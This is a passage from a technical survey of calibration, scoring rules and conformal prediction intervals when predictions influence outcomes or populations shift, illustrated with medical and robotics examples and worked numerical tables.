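Another approach is to recalibrate repeatedly. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a step-by-step calibration process that provably keeps a chosen risk under control while the predictions influence the outcomes. But careless retraining can do harm. According to research cited in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), relying too much on a model's predictions raises its false positive rate if it later trains on cases it made predictions for.

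### Scoring forecasts that people act on

Under a proper scoring rule, the true distribution gets the best expected score if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, but a false forecast can score better if it does. In a medical version of an example from Boeken and colleagues, half the patients survive with treatment 0 and a quarter with treatment 1, and the doctor picks the treatment with the higher forecast survival rate.

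| Forecast for treatment 0 | Forecast for treatment 1 | Doctor's choice | Survival | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | treatment 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | treatment 1 | 25% | 0.19 |

The false forecast gets the better score because outcomes under treatment 1 are easier to predict. No one gets treatment 0, so nobody finds out that the 20% is wrong, and the forecast for treatment 1 is perfectly calibrated. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general avoid this problem if the forecast may influence the action in any way.

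They offer two solutions. If the doctor always picks the treatment with the best expected result, one can pay the forecaster for the patient's result, plus a small bonus for accuracy. With one point per survivor and a bonus of 0.2 times (1 − Brier score), true forecasts earn 0.65 points on average and the false ones earn 0.41. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected results between the treatments, so setting it requires a lower bound on that difference.

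The other solution is to score only the miscalibration, by subtracting an estimate of the outcome's variance from the Brier score. In the example, both forecasters would then get zero on average, so lying no longer improves the score, but telling the truth about treatment 0 doesn't improve it either. This method requires several outcomes under the same treatment and forecast.

Neither solution checks the forecast for a treatment that nobody receives. If doctors choose the treatment at random for some patients, with known probabilities, one can divide each patient's score by the probability of the treatment that patient received. Forecasts for both treatments then count in full, and forecasts that match the true probabilities have the best expected score.

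### Good ranking and worse outcomes

Medical models often go into use after tests of accuracy alone. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how this can harm patients. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer, and wants to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. With invented numbers, two equally large groups and no benefit for slow-growing tumours, six-month survival changes as follows:

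| | Fast-growing | Slow-growing | All patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 40% | 60% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients better than before because its use further harmed the group that was already worse off. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful uses that raised AUROC by more than 0.1. Conversely, if doctors give an effective drug only to high-risk patients, those patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's and AUROC falls. A hospital may then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

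A calibration check would detect the change in the table, since the forecast of 40% survival for fast-growing tumours is now 20 points too high. But a useful model also loses its calibration. When a forecast of a 40% heart attack risk leads doctors to prescribe the drug, only 20% of the patients have a heart attack. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, because each group gets either the same treatment as before or a different treatment that doesn't change its outcomes.

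The proof covers a single yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. With more inputs, the new policy may help some patients and harm others who have the same forecast. Even then, if the mix of patients stays the same and the model is calibrated in both periods, the average outcome at each forecast has not changed, so the model has not improved outcomes on average.

These results concern forecasts of risk under past practice. A model that gives the correct risk both with and without treatment can stay calibrated and still change decisions. To test whether using the model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which clinicians get access to it and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other aspects of care may have changed at the same time.

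### Models trained on simulated interventions

The methods above require the analyst to decide which variables to adjust for. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to infer this from the data. Each training step simulates a random causal system, draws a table of observational data from it, and simulates interventions on a yes-or-no treatment. The network takes the table, a new case's pre-treatment characteristics and the treatment value, and outputs a probability distribution for the outcome. Training improves the log score of that distribution on the simulated outcome. Once the network has been trained on millions of such systems, a user can give it a real table without supplying a causal graph.

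In tests on six kinds of simulated systems, Do-PFN predicted outcomes under intervention more accurately than ordinary regression methods. When the data and the causal graph would be enough to determine the effect, its prediction intervals were slightly too wide. In the case with an unobserved confounder, where no amount of data could determine the effect, its predictions were very uncertain and its intervals had about the right coverage.

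Coverage is possible without an identifiable effect because it is an average over simulated systems. Suppose the data fit two systems equally well, one with a treated risk of 10% and one with 30%, and the simulator produces both equally often. A forecast of 20% is then calibrated over all simulations, but at any real hospital it is ten percentage points off, and more data from that hospital would not help. Robertson and colleagues prove that the training makes the network's distribution as close as possible to the true one on average over the simulated systems. They acknowledge that its performance in practice depends on how well these systems resemble real ones. The coverage results do not test the effect of a mismatch, because the test systems used the same kinds of equation as the training systems. The paper also tests accuracy on two real datasets, but takes the "true" results of the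 interventions from a fitted causal model.

### Calibrated outcomes and calibrated effects

A treatment effect is the difference between the risks with and without treatment. Effect estimates are calibrated if, among patients with a predicted benefit of 20 percentage points, treatment lowers the average risk by 20 points. This can hold even when both predicted risks are wrong. If the true risks are 40% without treatment and 20% with it, a model that predicts 45% and 25% still gets the effect right. Do-PFN overpredicts outcomes slightly, and by a similar amount with and without treatment, so its effect estimates are better than its outcome forecasts.

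Conversely, calibrated forecasts for each treatment do not guarantee calibrated effects. Take two equally large groups of patients:

| Group | Predicted risk, untreated | True risk, untreated | Risk if treated (predicted and true) | Predicted benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
| B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 20 points | 10 points |

Patients with a forecast of 40% have an average untreated risk of 40%, and the forecasts of risk with treatment are exact. But a doctor who has enough of the drug for only one group would choose B, which benefits half as much as A.

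Effects are also harder to check, because no patient's record shows the outcome both with and without treatment. Researchers have to compare event rates between treated and untreated patients with similar predicted effects, and weight the patients if doctors did not assign treatment at random. With 100 patients in each arm of a randomized trial and risks of 40% and 20%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so one such comparison could hardly distinguish a benefit of 20 points from one of 10.

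Even if we know both risks exactly, we cannot work out how many patients benefit. If the risk of a heart attack is 40% without the drug and 20% with it, the drug may prevent a heart attack in 20% of patients and harm nobody, or prevent one in 40% and cause one in another 20%. A trial that compares event rates cannot distinguish these two possibilities, however large it is. Conformal methods can still give intervals for a patient's outcome under each treatment.

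## How can prediction intervals be made valid after an intervention?

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any model, but only if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out cases used to set the intervals. After an intervention, an analyst can often restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new population. This requires knowing how the intervention changed the data, or at least how large the change could be.

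### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit a model on one part of the data.
2. For each case in the other part (the calibration cases), compute a score that measures how wrong the model was, such as the absolute error.
3. For coverage $1-\alpha$ with $n$ calibration cases, take the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. This score is the cutoff.
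4. For a new case, include every outcome whose score would be at most the cutoff. With absolute errors, the interval is the prediction plus or minus the cutoff.

Suppose nine calibration patients have scores of 1 to 9. For 80% coverage, the cutoff is the eighth smallest score, which is 8. For 90% coverage, it is the ninth, which is 9. If the new patient comes from the same distribution, her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10. This argument does not depend on how good the model is. For 95% coverage, the cutoff would be the tenth smallest score, but there are only nine scores, so the cutoff is infinite.

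### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to new populations with different inputs. Each case gets the weight $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, the same density ratio as in multicalibration. The new case also gets a weight, and its score is treated as infinite because its real score is unknown. The cutoff is the smallest score for which the cases scoring at or below it have at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight.

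In the example, let the new patient and the three patients with scores of 7 to 9 belong to a type that has become three times as common relative to everyone else. These four get a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, for a total of 18. The table gives the share of the total weight at or below each score.

| Weights | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Score 9 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
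| all equal | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 for scores 7–9 and the new patient | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

The cutoff rises from 8 to 9 for 80% coverage. For 90% coverage, it rises from 9 to infinity because the data contain too few patients of the new patient's type to support a finite interval.

To see why the weights work, suppose we look at all ten patients without knowing which one is new. If nothing has changed, each has a 1/10 probability of being the new one. After the shift, each patient's probability is proportional to their weight, so the new patient's score behaves like a draw from the weighted scores.

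Unequal weights make the calibration sample less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which gives 6.8 for the nine patients.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to shift two of the five inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from run to run than without a shift, entirely because the effective sample was smaller.

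Those weights were the true ones. In practice, the analyst can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability $p$ of being new, the input's weight is $p/(1-p)$, up to a constant that cancels. This requires inputs from the new population but not their outcomes. Average coverage with weights estimated this way was 91.0%.

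### How causal knowledge supplies the weights

In general, the right weight depends on the outcome as well as the inputs. But if the intervention leaves the outcome's distribution given the inputs unchanged, that part cancels:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

The analyst therefore needs causal knowledge to decide when weights based on the inputs are enough. They are enough after a campaign that changes only how much people smoke, but not if the technicians start marking more films and the model uses their marks.

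A causal graph can also make the ratio easier to estimate. In an example from Tibshirani and colleagues, ancestry influences thousands of genetic measurements, which influence life expectancy. If only the mix of ancestries changes, the ratio for all the variables together equals the ratio for ancestry alone.

If the outcome causes the inputs and only its base rate changes, the weight depends on the outcome instead. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this case, known as label shift, with the same weighted method. When the share of sick patients falls from 50% to 20%, sick calibration patients get a weight of 0.4 and healthy ones 1.6. To decide whether "sick" belongs in a new patient's prediction set, the analyst gives her the weight of a sick patient. Computing these weights requires an estimate of the new base rate.

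Another common intervention is a new policy for choosing actions. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, show that if the consequences of each action in each state have not changed, the weight splits into two factors:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in that state. Suppose a robot's gripper is empty twice as often as before, and the robot now moves fast in 60% of those cases instead of 20%. A fast move with an empty gripper then gets a weight of $2\times3=6$. The programmers may know the action factor exactly because they wrote both policies. The state factor is 1 for a single action taken from the old mix of states. After that, they have to estimate it, because the new actions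 change how often each state occurs.

### A robot with a new policy

Mittal and Gupta tested this on a *world model*, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after an action. They used 192 single steps from a real robot arm that picked, pushed and folded objects. They kept the network fixed and changed only how often large movements occurred. The network made larger errors on large movements (a correlation of 0.80), so the change affected the cases it predicted less accurately.

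The table gives the coverage of 90% prediction sets. The size of the shift is its total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event.

| Shift (total variation) | No weights | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
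| 25% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, ordinary sets covered 55.0% of outcomes, and learned weights restored coverage to 90.9%. The effective sample size fell from 500 to 73, and the sets became about 8% wider than without a shift.

Analysts often cap large weights so that a few cases do not dominate. Here a cap of 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%. Incorrect weights are correct for some other population, and Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage is at least 90% minus the total variation distance between that population and the real one. This distance was 0.9% for the learned weights, which guarantees coverage of at least 89.1%, and 18.7% for the capped weights, which guarantees at least 71.3%.

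The experiment is a favourable test of the method. The researchers built the shift so that their weight model, a logistic regression on movement size, could fit it exactly. They also drew the calibration and test cases from the same 192 steps, so the results don't show how the method works on new steps. The paper is a preprint. Its guarantee covers one prediction at a time, not a whole sequence of movements. A real policy might also choose actions that never occurred in the old data, and no weighting can correct for that.

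### Average coverage can hide poor coverage

Weighted intervals guarantee coverage averaged over the new population, and some groups can be worse off after the correction than before it. Suppose a model predicts tumour extent correctly on average, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1 for light smokers and 2 for heavy smokers. A campaign reduces the share of heavy smokers from 50% to 10%. With unlimited calibration data, the 90% intervals would have these properties:

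| Interval | Coverage, light smokers | Coverage, heavy smokers | Average, 50% heavy | Average, 10% heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the campaign, prediction ± 2.62 | 99% | 81% | 90% | 97% |
| reweighted for the new population, prediction ± 1.81 | 93% | 63% | 78% | 90% |

Reweighting brings the average back to 90% by shortening everyone's interval, so coverage for heavy smokers falls from 81% to 63%. Calibrating each group separately would fix this example, but this can't be done for every combination of inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a proof that if a method guarantees coverage at every input for any distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length wherever individual input values have probability zero.

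Scores that account for each prediction's uncertainty can help. In *conformalized quantile regression*, a model estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome for each input. The score is how far the outcome lies outside that range (negative if it lies inside), and the cutoff widens or narrows all the ranges by the same amount. If the estimated quantiles are accurate, coverage is close to the target for most inputs as well as on average.

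The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration samples that the analyst might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that, even without a shift, intervals from about half of all large calibration samples have less than the stated coverage. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the result may therefore be using intervals with less than the stated coverage.

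Building intervals for higher coverage than required makes it more likely that a given calibration sample will yield enough coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases and no shift, intervals built for 93.9% coverage have at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration samples. Weighting the cases to correct for a shift increases the number needed. With a 95% coverage target and weights of up to 4, one of Pournaderi's bounds gives finite intervals only from about 1,100 calibration cases, and a simpler bound needs 9,600. A more refined bound depends mainly on the average weight in the most heavily weighted part of the new population rather than on the single largest weight, so a very rare group with a large weight affects it less.

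### Intervals for outcomes under each treatment

The same weights give prediction intervals for a patient's outcome with or without a treatment. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) frames this as covariate shift between treated patients and all patients. If there is no hidden confounder, each treated patient gets the usual inverse-probability weight $1/e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ gets the treatment.

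The weights depend on which patients the intervals are for. To cover what would have happened to the *treated* patients without the drug, the analyst calibrates on untreated patients with weights $e(x)/(1-e(x))$. If doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, the weights are 4 for severe cases and 0.25 for mild ones.

An interval for a patient's missing outcome also gives an interval for her treatment effect. If a treated patient left hospital after 4 days, and the 90% interval for her stay without the drug is 6 to 13 days, then the 90% interval for the reduction in her stay is 2 to 9 days. For a new patient, both outcomes are unknown. The simplest solution is to build a 95% interval for each outcome and subtract one from the other. If the intervals are 3 to 8 days with the drug and 6 to 13 days without it, the interval for the effect runs from a stay 10 days shorter to one 2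 days longer. This interval has at least 90% coverage but is often wider than necessary.

In a randomized trial where everyone follows the assigned treatment, the analyst knows $e(x)$ exactly, and the guarantee for each outcome holds for any sample size and any model. Lei and Candès prove that, with observational data, coverage approaches at least the stated level if the estimates of either $e(x)$ or the outcome's quantiles become accurate. If some type of patient never gets the drug, both the weight and the interval are infinite.

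They compared the method with others in eight simulated settings with 1,000 patients each. Its 95% intervals covered almost exactly 95% of individual effects in all eight. A Bayesian method did well when outcomes varied equally for all patients but covered too few effects when some patients' outcomes varied more than others'. Two other methods, designed to give intervals for the *average* effect among similar patients, covered far too few individual effects and often missed the average effect too.

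### Allowing for hidden confounding

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* that the assumption of no hidden confounder cannot be tested in observational data. They and Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, independently developed equivalent procedures that replace this assumption with a limit $\Gamma$ on the strength of confounding. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the hidden factor may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most $\Gamma$. If such patients have a 50% chance of treatment overall, $\Gamma=2$ allows each patient's chance to be anywhere between 33% and 67%.

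The correct weight for an interval over all patients is then unknown, but up to a constant it lies between

$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Gamma\cdot\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}.$$

For each possible cutoff, the analyst assumes the worst case by giving scores up to the cutoff their lowest permitted weight and giving larger scores and the new case their highest.

For the same nine scores, with a 50% chance of treatment for everyone, the cutoff for 80% coverage is 8 when there is no hidden confounding ($\Gamma=1$). With $\Gamma=2$, the weights lie between 1.5 and 3, so the nine scores have at least $13.5/16.5 = 82\%$ of the weight and the cutoff is 9. With $\Gamma=3$, that minimum falls to 75%, below the required 80%, so the cutoff is infinite.

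Jin and colleagues ran simulations with up to 5,000 calibration cases and chose treatment assignments close to the worst case. Intervals with the correct $\Gamma$ kept at least the stated coverage, but intervals that ignored confounding fell below it.

The true $\Gamma$ cannot be learned from the data, so Jin and colleagues also report how large it would have to be to explain away each person's effect, which is the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the 90% interval for that effect includes zero. In data on a programme meant to change students' mindset, this value was above 1.05 for 20% of students and above 2 for 7.2%.

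This guarantee is also marginal. If the true $\Gamma$ is at most 2, the chance that a student has no positive effect but gets a value above 2 is at most 10%. Only 7.2% of students have such a value, so the guarantee could hold even if none of them had a positive effect. Jin and colleagues leave conclusions about selected groups to a companion paper.

### Calibrating on interventions that do not affect the outcome

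Some experiments involve many interventions, most or all of which are recorded, and many of these have no effect on the outcome of interest. Biologists, for instance, can switch off one gene at a time and measure all the others. *Partial Causal Structure Learning for Valid Selective Conformal Inference under Interventions* (Asiaee, Aryan and Long, 2026) predicts a gene's activity after a new intervention that does not affect it, and calibrates only on past interventions that don't affect it either. If the errors under all these interventions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, ordinary split conformal prediction gives valid intervals for the new intervention. These intervals can also be shorter than those calibrated on all the data if the model makes larger errors when an intervention affects the gene.

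The analyst doesn't need the whole causal graph, only a list of which interventions affect which genes. But mistakes in the list matter. If only $m$ of the $n$ interventions used for calibration really leave the gene unaffected, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{n-m}{m+1}.$$

One mistake among 50 lowers the guarantee from 90% to 88%, and five lower it to 79%. An analyst who knows an upper bound on the number of mistakes can compensate by aiming for higher coverage. For one mistake in 50 the target is 92%, but for five it would be more than 100%, so the interval is infinite. Leaving out a safe intervention only makes the calibration sample smaller, so when in doubt, it is better to assume that an intervention does affect the gene.

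The bound allows for the worst possible errors. When Asiaee and colleagues replaced 30% of the calibration scores with unsuitable ones in a simulation, coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.7%, although the bound would have allowed coverage below 50%. In their main simulation, calibrating on all interventions worked about as well as learning which ones to exclude, because few interventions affected any given variable.

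The experiments also included real data, in which 50 genes were switched off and about 5,000 were measured. Corrected 90% intervals covered 90.6% of outcomes where they were finite, but they were finite in only 59.8% of cases because there were about 40 calibration interventions. Ordinary weighted intervals covered 92.5% and were always finite. The correction used a share of mistakes computed from approximate labels, since nobody knows the true graph. An analyst would have to estimate that share, and the experiments do not test whether this is feasible.

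### Worst-case intervals when the mechanism changes

Weights based on the inputs fail if the intervention changes the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, as when dustier jobs made tumours vary more. Without outcomes from the new population, the analyst can only assume a limit on that change and make the intervals wide enough for the worst case within it.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs prediction sets that keep nearly the right coverage for every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the old one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that the adjustment is simple when the distance is total variation. If the distance is at most $r$, no event's probability can change by more than $r$, so intervals built for $90\% + r$ coverage still have at least 90% coverage after the shift. With $r=5\%$, the analyst uses 95% intervals. In the strongest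 robot experiment, $r$ was 64%, so the required coverage would have exceeded 100% and the interval would have been infinite, although weights almost completely solved the problem in that experiment.

Other distances can give finite but wide intervals. The dustier jobs doubled the noise's standard deviation, a change with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.81. To guarantee 90% coverage for every change of that size, the interval needs about 99.999% coverage on the old data. For tumour extent, it must then extend about 4.4 on either side instead of 1.64, although 3.3 would be enough for this particular change. If we don't assume normal errors, finding a cutoff that extreme would take more than 80,000 calibration cases.

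When both the inputs and the mechanism change, it is better to handle the two changes separately, as *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) proposes. The analyst uses weights to correct for the change in inputs and applies the worst-case allowance only to the change in mechanism. If the outcome's distribution at each input shifts by at most 5% in total variation, weighted intervals built for 95% coverage have at least 90% coverage, however much the inputs change.

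The size of the allowance remains a judgement. Cauchois and colleagues estimate how much shift to expect from the available data, but this works only if the next intervention resembles the variation seen so far.

### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

If outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, the analyst can adjust the intervals continually without assuming anything about the shift. Mittal and Gupta cite *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, by Gibbs and Candès (2021), for this approach. The idea is to widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them slightly after each success. Let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate that the analyst aims for at step $t$, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the interval misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. With a long-run target of $\alpha$ and a step size $c$, the update is

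$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + c\,(\alpha - m_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $c=0.05$, a miss lowers the next rate by 4.5 percentage points and a success raises it by half a point. If the rate drops below 0 the interval becomes infinite, and if it rises above 1 the interval becomes empty, so the rate can never move far outside that range. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T m_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{cT}.$$

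With $\alpha_1=0.1$, the share of misses after 1,000 patients is therefore within 2 percentage points of 10%. This holds however the data change, even if the mechanism changes repeatedly or people respond to the forecasts.

But the coverage guarantee holds only on average over time. Giving 90% of patients infinite intervals and the rest empty ones would also satisfy it. After a sudden change, several patients get intervals that are too short before the method adjusts. The method is also of little use for predicting the ten-year risk of heart disease, because doctors act on the forecasts long before the first outcomes arrive.

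The table compares the methods. Coverage means marginal coverage throughout.

| Method | What the analyst must know | What it guarantees | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | New cases come from the old distribution | Coverage for such cases | Too many misses, visible only once outcomes arrive |
| Weighted conformal | The density ratio, and that the outcome's mechanism is unchanged | Coverage in the new population | Few effective cases or infinite intervals; a changed mechanism gives no warning |
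| Counterfactual intervals | Treatment probabilities, and that there is no hidden confounder | Coverage of outcomes under each treatment | Infinite intervals where overlap is missing; hidden confounding gives no warning |
| Sensitivity bounds | A limit $\Gamma$ on hidden confounding | Coverage for any confounder within the limit | Very wide intervals; a limit set too low gives no warning |
| Selective calibration | Which interventions leave the outcome unaffected, or a limit on mistakes | Coverage for new interventions that also leave it unaffected | Lost coverage, or infinite intervals after correction |
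| Worst-case sets | The type and maximum size of the shift | Coverage for every distribution within the limit | Very wide intervals; a larger shift gives no warning |
| Online recalibration | Each outcome soon after its forecast | The share of misses over a long period | Runs of misses after a change, and intervals that vary widely in length |
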